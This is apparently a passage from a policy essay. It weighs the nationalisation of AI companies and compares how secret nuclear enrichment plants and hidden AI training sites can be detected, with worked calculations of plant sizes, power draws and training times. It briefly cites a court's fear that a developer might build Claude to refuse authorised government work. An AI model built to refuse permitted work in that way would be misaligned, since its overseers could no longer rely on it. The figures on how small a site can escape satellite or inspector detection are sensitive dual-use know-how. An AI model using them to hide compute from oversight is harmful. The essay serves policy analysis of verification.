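Even if every step of the argument is right, nationalisation does not follow. A company that does what the government wants can stay private and make money. DuPont did what Groves wanted during the Manhattan Project and remained a private company. The state needs only final authority over how the technology is used, which is much less control than the wartime programme had.

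Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a stronger forecast in 2024. He thought it an "insane proposition" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. He expected the core research team to move to a secure site under a government project sometime between late 2026 and 2028. That period has begun, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still run their own research, though the move could still happen by 2028.

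### Where the critics disagree

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, replied to both men. Patel (2026) argues in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* that a bomb does one thing, whereas AI is closer to industrialisation, which changed the whole economy. Industrialisation also made bombers and chemical weapons possible. Free societies responded by banning or regulating those weapons, and did not give the state the right to requisition any factory or destroy any manufacturer that refused its terms.

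This doesn't really weaken the first step, since industrialisation shifted power between states about as much as anything ever has. It counts against the second step, because governments accepted private ownership of that power for two centuries. They made exceptions in wartime, though courts sometimes limited them. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most US steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

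Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, made a similar argument against Aschenbrenner in 2024. He granted that AI would soon be able to do all mental work and that armies would depend on it. But armies also depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, he argued, and governments mostly buy those from private industry. A rival with plenty of jet engines and electric power still can't build a stealth bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. The state can therefore leave most of the supply chain open and guard the last few steps. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the government oversees nearly every step.

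Tabarrok's argument depends on how much work remains after a company has trained the model. If AI is "intelligence on tap", which the military has to combine with secret data and its own tools, guarding the data and tools may be enough. If the model can do almost any task on command, he accepts that governments will fight to keep others away from it. His evidence for the first possibility was that GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, solved only about 2 per cent of a set of real software problems, while a product that wrapped a model in extra software solved 14 to 23 per cent. Models now complete long software tasks with much less help, which weakens that evidence and moves AI some way towards the second possibility, which he was arguing against, but his argument from the history of steel and electricity still holds.

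Patel also disputes the second step because Anthropic was not the only supplier. A government has a weak case for overriding one company's property rights when it can sign a contract with half a dozen competitors. OpenAI's agreement on the day of the announcement supports this. But he agrees that a company should not stay private if it becomes the only one able to build overwhelming military AI. His disagreement with Thompson therefore rests largely on a forecast about competition. Patel expects rivals to match today's best models within about a year. By 2028, he expects that a government could run an open-weight model if every leading company refused to work with it.

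Gibbons finds a different fault in the comparison. A president who launches a nuclear weapon does the damage directly, while a company that releases a model gives it to people who may do damage later. She quotes two other experts who say that releasing such a capability to the public has no nuclear equivalent. A takeover would therefore be less useful than Thompson's argument implies, because seizing Anthropic would give the government the company's models but would not take similar abilities away from anyone else.

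The third step assumes that the government can break a large AI company. Its first attempt went badly. Anthropic lost a customer, but a court blocked the government's other measures. Patel doubts that the threat will get stronger with time. If suppliers such as Amazon come to write and run most of their software with Claude, a ban on using it for Pentagon work would force them to choose between Claude and the Pentagon, which provides a tiny fraction of their revenue. He also thinks the government has many other ways to influence AI companies, including permits for new power plants, antitrust cases and quiet pressure on other contractors, so it may not need an open fight.

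The financing would make a takeover harder still. Tooze, in *Against historic normalization* (2026), reports a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas much of the American economy now depends on AI spending. This is a better argument against stopping AI than against nationalising it, since a government could take over the companies and keep building. But it would then have to replace investors' money with taxes or debt, and the sums would be far larger than for the wartime programme.

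### Whether a state should take over

Thompson's argument is a prediction about power, and he sets aside a moral argument that he also finds convincing. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, argues that elected leaders, not corporate executives, should decide how the military behaves. If a company limits "autonomous" weapons or "mass" surveillance, an executive has to decide what those words mean in the middle of an operation. Luckey sells weapons to the Pentagon and so has an interest in the question, but his point is serious, and Patel partly agrees. Patel says that as defence secretary he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms too, since an army cannot let a supplier hold an off switch. He objects that the government then tried to destroy a company for declining to sell.

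Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison does help show how much depends on individuals. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and a few chief executives decide which AI models to release. Many people find both arrangements alarming. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's authority to strike first, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch. Transferring control of AI from a chief executive to a president would still leave it with one person unless new laws came with the transfer.

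Patel sees no reason to think that the White House or the Pentagon would be better custodians of AI than the companies. His main worry is surveillance, which AI makes cheap. The United States has about 100 million security cameras. If software processes one frame from each every ten seconds, at 1,000 tokens per frame, and a good open-weight model costs ten cents per million tokens, monitoring each camera costs about $315 a year, and monitoring all of them about $30 billion. Patel expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold every year, which would cut the total to $300 million two years later. Because a government could do this with a model anyone can download, state ownership of Anthropic or OpenAI would hardly change the danger. Patel concludes that only laws against such surveillance can prevent it.

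Some politicians want public ownership for the money. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that a national wealth fund hold half of the stock of AI companies such as OpenAI for the public. Altman told Sanders that he could not support 50 per cent but liked the general idea, according to *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026). Trump spoke of a "partnership with the American public", and his administration had already taken 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends such deals for their civic benefits. A 10 per cent stake gives the public a share of the profits but little say over what a company builds. If the shares carried votes, a 50 per cent stake could bring control, which would effectively be nationalisation.

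### Licences instead of ownership

Between 1954 and 1964, the United States moved from owning civilian nuclear power to licensing it. Similarly, Anthropic's safety plan, as Patel quotes it, says that governance of the most advanced AI systems may come to resemble the regulation of nuclear energy or finance more than today's regulation of software.

The European Union has gone furthest in this direction. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it, although the Act does not require a licence before release. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By default, companies have extra duties for models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, including assessing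 the most serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

Two US Senate bills from September 2025 take opposite approaches to federal control of AI companies. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that developers of the largest models submit them to a testing programme in the Department of Energy. A developer who released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation. Senator Ted Cruz's bill would instead let companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules that hinder new AI products. The Trump administration has leaned towards Cruz's approach. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace in September 2026, Trump warned that tighter safety rules could help China, according to Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026).

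Patel expects the wrong leaders to use a licensing agency as a weapon. Regulators would have to apply terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threats to national security", and a president could stretch them to cover a model that criticises tariffs or refuses to help with surveillance. He points out that the administration had already used a procurement law and a Korean War statute against Anthropic, although Congress wrote neither with AI in mind. Such abuse is possible, but the Anthropic case also supports passing a law on AI. Officials improvised with those statutes partly because no AI law defined the limits of their powers, and they also improvised the export-control order that froze the company's models in June 2026. A narrow statute with a right of appeal might leave them less room to improvise. Nuclear regulators can define their terms more easily, because they can write a licence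 in kilograms and percentages of uranium-235.

### What a government can know about unreleased models

Because the Atomic Energy Commission owned its plants, its own staff could go in and weigh what came out, an advantage that a licensing agency lacks. A government that does not build AI models has to learn about them from the companies, which may be its only source on models that nobody outside has used. Singh, in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (2026), argues that only the AI laboratories can measure who is ahead, so officials get their figures from people who profit from the race. This is overstated for released models, which outsiders test constantly, but much closer to the truth for models still inside the company.

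Most existing schemes take effect late in a model's development. Hassabis's proposal would give testers up to 30 days to examine a model before release. The EU's Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, although a developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for extra duties. The Commission can therefore know that a large model exists some time before it can do much about it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 goes further by covering the largest developers' internal use of their models. These developers must assess the catastrophic risks from that use themselves and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments.

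Even a government that buys a model cannot easily check whether the developer has trained it to refuse certain work, because such a refusal is spread across the model's weights and may appear only in the situation it was meant for. The appeals court sided with the Pentagon partly because the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The judges did not need proof that Anthropic had done so.

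Seizing an AI company would give officials the model's weights, the training records and the right to ask questions. They could run and test the model for as long as they liked, but they would still depend on the engineers who trained it to explain what they had tried and what had gone wrong, and those engineers could resign. The US government owned Hanford, which DuPont had built, but still went back to DuPont in 1950 to build new reactors.

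## The physical footprint of bomb-making

The United States knew what Hanford produced because it owned the plant. A government assessing a foreign plant has to rely on its physical footprint, meaning the buildings, power, heat, materials and people that an outsider could detect. A bomb programme's footprint can be huge or surprisingly small, depending mainly on how it makes its fissile material.

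### What a weapons programme gives off

Both routes to a bomb start with uranium ore, and satellites can easily pick out uranium mines and the mills that process the ore. A programme making material for ten bombs a year would need 40 to 80 tonnes of natural uranium annually, according to the US National Academies' 2005 study *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*. But finding a mine doesn't establish what the uranium is for, since power stations need it too.

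Plutonium production is hard to hide because reactors give off a lot of heat. A reactor that makes 8 kg of plutonium a year, one significant quantity, releases about 30 megawatts of heat. Infrared sensors on satellites or high-flying aircraft can detect this even if it warms the surroundings by only a few degrees, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), written for the US Congress. Building the reactor beside a power station would make the heat less conspicuous. In 1986 American satellites photographed steam rising from a cooling tower in North Korea, which confirmed that the country's first plutonium reactor was running.

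When operators reprocess used fuel, they chop it up and dissolve it in acid. This releases krypton-85, a gas that is difficult to trap because it hardly reacts with anything. A 1999 study for the IAEA estimated that in calm conditions a sampler could detect a small plant's krypton from more than 100 km downwind. But decades of reprocessing have left a lot of krypton-85 in the atmosphere. *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* warns that this background quickly masks a small plant's emissions, so fixed stations would have to be close together to find a plant at an unknown location. It suggests collecting air at random places instead. A determined operator could also make detection harder by freezing the krypton out of the exhaust.

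Centrifuge enrichment is much harder to detect without visiting the site. The uranium hexafluoride gas in the machines turns into a fine dust when it meets damp air, leaving unmistakable evidence of uranium processing. But very little gas escapes, because most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so a leak mainly lets air in. The IAEA study estimated that a plant making 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year would lose between 0.01 and 1 gram. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Scott Kemp concluded in Physics Today (2008) that nobody could detect such a plant from more than a few kilometres away.

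Uranium dust is very hard to remove from a building. Inspectors wipe walls and equipment with a cloth, and laboratories can analyse single particles from it that are a thousandth of a millimetre across. The proportions of uranium isotopes show whether someone has enriched the material, and roughly how far.

Intelligence services also watch what a country buys. One warning about North Korea came when it ordered aluminium tubes whose dimensions suited a Pakistani centrifuge design. Purchases can also mislead. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials cited the country's orders of aluminium tubes as evidence of a centrifuge programme, but the tubes were for rockets.

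The most obvious sign is a test explosion, which seismometers can detect thousands of kilometres away. They recorded North Korea's first test in 2006, even though it was far smaller than the Hiroshima explosion, but by then the country already had a bomb. South Africa built six bombs in the 1980s and tested none of them, although a Soviet satellite had spotted its desert test site in 1977.

Once a state has fissile material, building the bomb itself leaves little to see. A building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons, and their radiation is detectable only within about 100 metres, or less with shielding. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, says in MIT News' *Explained* that a team could assemble a bomb in an office building or a big kitchen. Searches for secret programmes therefore concentrate on the plants that make the material.

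### The work in one bomb's uranium

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. A plant takes in a mass F of uranium (the feed) and splits it into a mass P of enriched product and a mass W of waste. If x is the share of uranium-235 in each of them, then no uranium goes missing when

F = P + W and F·x(F) = P·x(P) + W·x(W)

and the separative work is

ΔU = P·V(P) + W·V(W) − F·V(F), where V = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

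The physicist Paul Dirac derived the value function V, which is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture gets purer in either direction. ΔU therefore measures how much the plant has separated the two kinds of atom.

Suppose a state wants 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, which contains 22.5 kg of uranium-235, slightly less than a significant quantity. It starts from natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and leaves waste that is 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

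- The feed is F = 25 × (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 5,456 kg, which leaves about 5,431 kg of waste.
- The values of V are 1.7578 for the product, 5.7713 for the waste and 4.8689 for the feed.
- The work is ΔU = 44 + 31,344 − 26,565, or about 4,820 units.

The plant therefore has to process almost five and a half tonnes of uranium to get 25 kg. More than half the work goes into the first few per cent of enrichment, because that is when the plant handles the most material.

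In 1945, enriching uranium for a bomb took an enormous plant. The diffusion plant at Oak Ridge pumped uranium gas through nearly 3,000 stages, in a main building that covered about 180,000 square metres. Early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, according to a passage by Kemp quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). Even the more efficient diffusion plants built after the war used about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit of separative work, so 4,820 units would take nearly 12 million kilowatt-hours, or an average of 1.3 megawatts for a year.

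Enriching uranium with centrifuges takes a much smaller plant than diffusion does. The National Academies estimated that 10,000 centrifuges, covering 10,000 square metres and drawing 300 kilowatts, could make material for ten bombs a year. A tenth of that plant, with 1,000 centrifuges in 1,000 square metres, could make enough for one bomb in about a year. It would draw some 30 kilowatts, about one-fortieth of the electricity diffusion would need for the same job.

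Enriching uranium for one bomb by gaseous diffusion takes 1.3 megawatts, a load that would not stand out in an industrial district. Electricity use was therefore never the main sign of bomb-making. But diffusion is hard to do on a small scale because each of its thousands of stages needs its own compressor. A simple centrifuge plant needs only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons grade.

Wood, Glaser and Kemp give a higher figure for a typical centrifuge plant, 160 watts per square metre, which would bring the plant in the example to 160 kilowatts. The difference probably reflects older machines. They say this is about as much power per square metre as a building where people prepare food uses, while a diffusion plant uses 10,000 watts per square metre. Even at the higher figure, the centrifuge plant would give off less than 1 percent of the 30 megawatts from a reactor that makes one bomb's worth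 of plutonium a year. Kemp estimated in 2014 that a centrifuge plant for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million, fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

### How hidden sites came to light

Iraq hid its programme partly inside a site that inspectors already visited. In the early 1980s it began work on calutrons, the magnetic separators used at wartime Oak Ridge. It ran some of them at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, which IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but they went only to the buildings on their list. The calutron programme went unrecognised for about nine years, until Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to let inspectors go wherever they wanted.

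By the time inspectors arrived, Iraq had removed much of the equipment and prepared cover stories. The inspectors took hundreds of samples from surfaces, soil, plants and water. Some of the uranium in them contained far less uranium-235 than the waste from any commercial enrichment plant, and only magnets or lasers could have removed so much. Experts took a while to believe that anyone would still use magnets. A defector's information also helped, and after three inspections Iraqi officials admitted to the programme.

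Calutrons are inefficient and give off a lot of heat, so they were not an especially discreet way for Iraq to enrich uranium. Outsiders missed the program largely because they weren't looking for it. The IAEA later told the Office of Technology Assessment that routine swabbing in the 1980s would easily have exposed the work, although Iraq might then have put the machines somewhere else.

Iran kept its centrifuge programme secret for longer. An opposition group revealed the plant under construction at Natanz in August 2002, more than 15 years after the programme began. Inspectors who went there in 2003 found particles of highly enriched uranium, which suggested that some of the equipment had come from abroad. The National Academies take a more favourable view of the delay, because evidence of a secret enrichment programme had begun to emerge by 1995 and Iran had still not produced a significant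 amount of highly enriched uranium by August 2002.

American, British and French intelligence services found Iran's next secret enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow near the city of Qom, before it had enriched any uranium. In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about the site, and the three governments announced their discovery a few days later. Iran said construction began in 2007, but satellite images showed earlier activity there, so the plant had been hidden from inspectors for at least two years.

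Syria showed that even a reactor can be hard to recognise. It began building one in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images by 2006, but Syria had put a plain outer shell around the reactor and hidden the cooling pipes. The reactor had never run, so it gave off no heat for infrared sensors to detect. Photographs from inside reached Israeli and American intelligence in 2007, and Israel bombed the site that September.

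The outside world learned of North Korea's centrifuge hall because North Korea chose to show it. In November 2010, officials took Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, to see what they said were 2,000 working centrifuges at Yongbyon, probably the most closely watched nuclear site in the country. North Korea had expelled inspectors in April 2009. In the 19 months since, it had fitted out the hall inside an old fuel factory whose roof was clearly visible to satellites the whole time.

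A second North Korean site, at Kangson, may be an exception. Montgomery writes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that heat from the building probably led to its discovery. Wood, Glaser and Kemp, by contrast, thought infrared imaging could not detect a centrifuge plant. Both claims may be true, since a warm roof can strengthen suspicion of a particular building without being distinctive enough to find it in a search of a whole country.

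People and documents did more than remote sensors to expose the programmes in Iraq, Iran and Syria. Satellite images showed buildings but often not what was inside them, and swabs were most useful once inspectors knew which building to enter. These cases include only programmes that were discovered, so they do not indicate how many others have stayed hidden.

### Kemp's argument and the replies

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that the centrifuge had undermined the usual ways of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The basic design dates from the 1960s and has long been public, and ordinary industry now has the skills and tools to build it. Kemp studied centrifuge programmes in about 20 countries, as well as once-secret American and British studies, and concluded that nearly any state could now build the machine without foreign help or export-controlled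 materials. Because a small plant is also hard to detect, a state could make bomb material in secret using its own resources.

If that is right, export controls cannot stop a capable state and inspectors may not know where to look. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp said that governments should therefore pay more attention to why states want the bomb, by reducing the threats they face and making nuclear weapons a source of shame rather than status. He saw the ability to run a research programme as the remaining barrier. Bad management seems to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. But most of the countries that mastered centrifuges, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb.

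Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, largely agrees. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, he counts 13 of the 20 countries as having built enrichment plants without outside help. He stresses that Kemp did not want to abolish export controls, which still force a state to spend time developing its own machines and make very good ones harder to build. Jenkins credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty with much of the restraint. Only nine of its members are known or suspected to have pursued secret nuclear work, and most stopped well short of a bomb.

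Montgomery is more sceptical of the danger and uses some of Kemp's evidence. He looks at Pakistan, Iran and Libya, which relied on centrifuge plans stolen from a European company. The plans were incomplete, and the people who had them lacked the designers' practical knowledge. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took about six years to complete its centrifuge design, while countries that developed a simpler machine themselves took an average of two. The shared design also meant that all three countries needed the same parts, which intelligence services could track. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuge technology slowed the spread of the bomb.

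That answers people who fear the black market, but it barely addresses Kemp's main worry. The states that got into trouble had taken a shortcut. A state that built the simple machine from local materials would avoid both the delay and the trail of purchases. Montgomery's better point is that those governments took the shortcut because they didn't trust their own industry, and future ones may make the same mistake.

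The National Academies study appeared nine years before Kemp's article, but it contains the most direct challenge to him on detection. It reviewed American intelligence on the Soviet Union and more than a dozen later programmes, and found that in every known case the United States had learned of the effort well before the country had a bomb. It concluded that a secret programme would very likely be detected early. The known cases exclude any programme that nobody found, but the Academies also thought a secret programme would need at least several hundred people, any one of whom might talk. South Africa's bomb programme employed about 1,000 over its lifetime. Kemp's small plant needs only a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians, who could keep a secret more easily than several hundred people, though a complete programme would need more staff to convert the uranium and build the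 weapon.

There is less disagreement about the sensors themselves. The Academies accepted that secret centrifuge plants could not be reliably detected over large areas at reasonable cost. Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, found that no robust system for detecting secret programmes from their emissions was in use anywhere, and that simple countermeasures could defeat many of the methods. He has since proposed scattering cheap, solar-powered boxes around a country to detect the dust from uranium hexafluoride. Weather records could then be used to trace a detection back to a few city blocks, where inspectors could ask to look inside buildings.

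Inspectors could also watch the uranium instead of the plant. Wood, Glaser and Kemp suggested extending safeguards to natural uranium hexafluoride, starting at the factories that make it. A secret plant like the one in the example would need more than five tonnes of uranium for each bomb. Its operators would have to divert the uranium from an inspected factory or build a secret factory too, which would add to the footprint.

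## The physical footprint of AI training

A secret centrifuge plant could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year using the power of a single diesel generator. The largest AI data centres draw more electricity than San Diego, but developers use them both for the newest models and to serve paying customers. A secret training project might need less power and be easier to hide.

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation, so the site needed to reach a given level of ability gets smaller each year. Even if nobody could hide a frontier data centre, a model as good as today's could be trained in an ordinary-looking building a few years from now.

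### The largest data centres

The research group Epoch AI keeps a public catalogue of AI data centres, and counts buildings within about 10 km of each other as one site if they share an owner or operator. These were the five that drew the most power in late November 2026:

| Site | Owner | Power for computing | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
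| Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

All five are in the United States. Together, the 99 sites in the catalogue can draw 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand. Computing accounts for 15.7 gigawatts of that, and cooling and other overheads account for the rest. Average use is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity.

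The record for computing power at one site was about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and has doubled every seven months since, according to Epoch AI. Microsoft is building a site in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. Infrared sensors can detect a reactor that makes one significant quantity of plutonium a year, and Colossus 2 at full power gives off about 40 times as much heat. Colossus 2 can also be found without infrared, because AI companies announce their sites to investors, whereas the Army hid Hanford from most of Congress. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers start from those announcements, news reports, social media and other databases, then use satellite images, permits and company documents to work out how big each site is. They often infer the power supply from the cooling equipment on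 the roof or beside the building.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives a four-in-five chance that an estimate of power capacity is within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. It ranked New Carlisle first at the start of November, with Colossus 2 at about 946 MW, so even a good estimate can be out of date within weeks.

A catalogue built this way works less well where owners disclose less. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* does list Chinese sites, including one that Huawei runs at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. There may be much bigger ones. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) relays a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a 1-gigawatt site equipped entirely with Chinese chips and has switched part of it on. That news came from the press, as it usually does with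 American sites, so it doesn't show how well satellites could find a site whose owner wanted to keep it secret.

### How small a site satellites can find

The best attempt to find the lower limit is *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory. The paper examines eight proposals for checking international AI agreements to see which measures would stop working as sites got smaller. It concludes that efforts to find hidden sites would fail first, and that inspectors could still watch chips they already knew about and could probably keep track of new ones.

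Cooling equipment is the main sign that a building is a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and could fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones.

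A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container cooled by a few outdoor air-conditioning units, a kind that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings already have. A drone or aircraft would take sharper pictures than a satellite, but only of the outside, and it would need access to the airspace.

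Koopmanschap and Barten checked this reasoning against a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. Since the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range.

Recognising a data centre in a satellite image is also easier than finding one in a whole country. A program that catches every large data centre may also flag many factories and warehouses, and somebody would have to check them all. Epoch AI's researchers, who search for data centres themselves, say that sites below about 100 MW are harder to find. So 10 MW seems a reasonable figure for the size of site that satellites can help confirm, but a rather optimistic one for what a search would find.

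Electricity records could narrow the search, because a data centre draws roughly the same power day and night and most buildings don't. A power company can notice a steady 10 MW load, but AI isn't the only possible source. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW in 2023, and thought their estimate was probably too low. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. At 100 kW, the candidates include millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone.

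Using power records also requires the power company's cooperation, which a rival state's company probably won't give. Even domestic records are becoming less complete, because developers increasingly build their own power supply. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas generation planned for this purpose. A gas plant large enough for Colossus 2 is easy to photograph, so private generation hides medium-sized sites better than giant ones.

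Other sensors add little to a search. Ground instruments can pick up vibration and noise from fans and compressors, which might help with an underground site, but they have to be nearby, so whoever places them must already suspect the site. Monitoring internet traffic is not much better, since the heavy traffic in a normal training run stays inside the building.

A small AI training site with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kW, roughly as much as a centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year. A former centrifuge plant still has uranium dust on its walls, but training a model leaves no comparable trace. If the operators have removed the chips, inspectors will find a room with a lot of cabling and air conditioning.

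### Chips without a known owner

Another way to look for hidden sites is to count the chips and see how many are unaccounted for. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to the companies that owned them. They attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

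Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, the sites that Epoch AI had located held only 15 per cent of the chips. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), the located sites amounted to about 27 per cent of deployed computing power by July 2026, although that figure includes sites still under construction. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a government that wanted a full list could surely do better.

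Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the remaining chips and leave something like a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. This limit is very loose, because a million H100s would have about two-thirds of the computing power of Colossus 2. The limit also assumes that none of the known owners is hiding chips. Iraq ran its secret calutrons at a research centre that inspectors visited regularly. A government could similarly take over some of a domestic company's chips without changing the sales records.

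The 10,000-chip figure applies to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Concealment might therefore raise the threshold for reliable detection about tenfold, to sites that draw around 100 MW. They admit that this is the least certain part of their analysis.

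The study lists several other weaknesses. The 10,000-chip figure rests on one piece of public research, Clymer's, which shows that detection works at that size but doesn't show that it fails for everything smaller. Intelligence agencies may have better methods. The study leaves out consumer graphics cards, which can also do AI work. It considers only what is technically possible, and legal or commercial objections might stop inspectors before technical limits do. It also doesn't work out how the United States and China would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

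Informants could fill some of the gap, as they did in Iraq and Syria. But smaller sites employ fewer people, and a container of chips needs hardly anyone on site. The National Academies were confident that a secret bomb programme would leak because it would have several hundred staff. A small AI project would need skilled researchers, but they could work in an ordinary office far from the chips.

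### How a big training run becomes a small one

These limits matter more as the computation needed for a given ability falls. The time a training run takes is

t = C / (n × r)

where C is the number of operations, n the number of chips and r the useful operations each chip performs per second. For an H100 in practice, r is about 4 × 10^14. Suppose a model takes 10^25 operations to train.

- With 10,000 chips, t = 10^25 / (10^4 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.
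- With 100 chips, t is 100 times longer, or about eight years.

No developer would plan an eight-year run, but better methods could shorten it. If they cut the computation needed for the same ability by a factor of six each year, the developer would need 36 times fewer operations after two years, about 2.8 × 10^23, and the 100 chips would finish in about 80 days. Hardware that fits in a container could then do training that previously needed a site on the edge of what satellites can recognise.

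The change causes problems for inspectors well before that point. A developer willing to wait 29 days would need about 1,700 chips after one year and 280 after two. A run of 10^26 operations, which takes 30,000 H100s about three months, could be done on 10,000 in the same time after seven months of progress at this rate.

Uranium enrichment also became more efficient. Centrifuges cut the electricity needed for a bomb's worth of uranium about fortyfold, close to the 36-fold saving in the example, but that took decades and left the amount of separative work unchanged. In AI, the amount of computation needed for training also falls, and faster chips shrink the site further.

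The example makes training look somewhat easier for a small developer than it would be. It counts one successful run but none of the experiments and failures that come before it. It also assumes the developer has learned the better methods, some of which companies keep secret.

### Whether sixfold a year is right

The rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They took 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 tests and fitted them to a single scale of ability. They then assumed that

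ability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the number of operations in training. The number k measures how much a model gains from more computation, and b measures how good the training methods are. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in size. On average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

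The three families give quite different answers, and the last column shows what each would mean for the 100 chips:

| Basis for k | Yearly fall in computation | Time for 100 chips after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4-fold | 181 days |
| First Llama | 5-fold | 116 days |
| Average of the three | 6-fold | 80 days |
| Llama 3.1 | 20-fold | 7 days |

Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, which they can't explain, but they saw no strong reason to drop it. Allowing for statistical error, their estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold fall each year. Sixfold is a fair central guess, but a government should not build a detection system that depends on it.

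Another reason to doubt the 80 days is that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Ho and colleagues had too little data to test this and assumed that the saving was the same at every size. The run in the example is 36 times smaller than the original, so some of the gains measured on bigger models may not carry over. However, Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which learn partly from a stronger model's output, so a developer with access to a good model might save more than the estimate allows.

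In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). His colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computation behind Claude and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He added that computing power remained an important basis for AI research.

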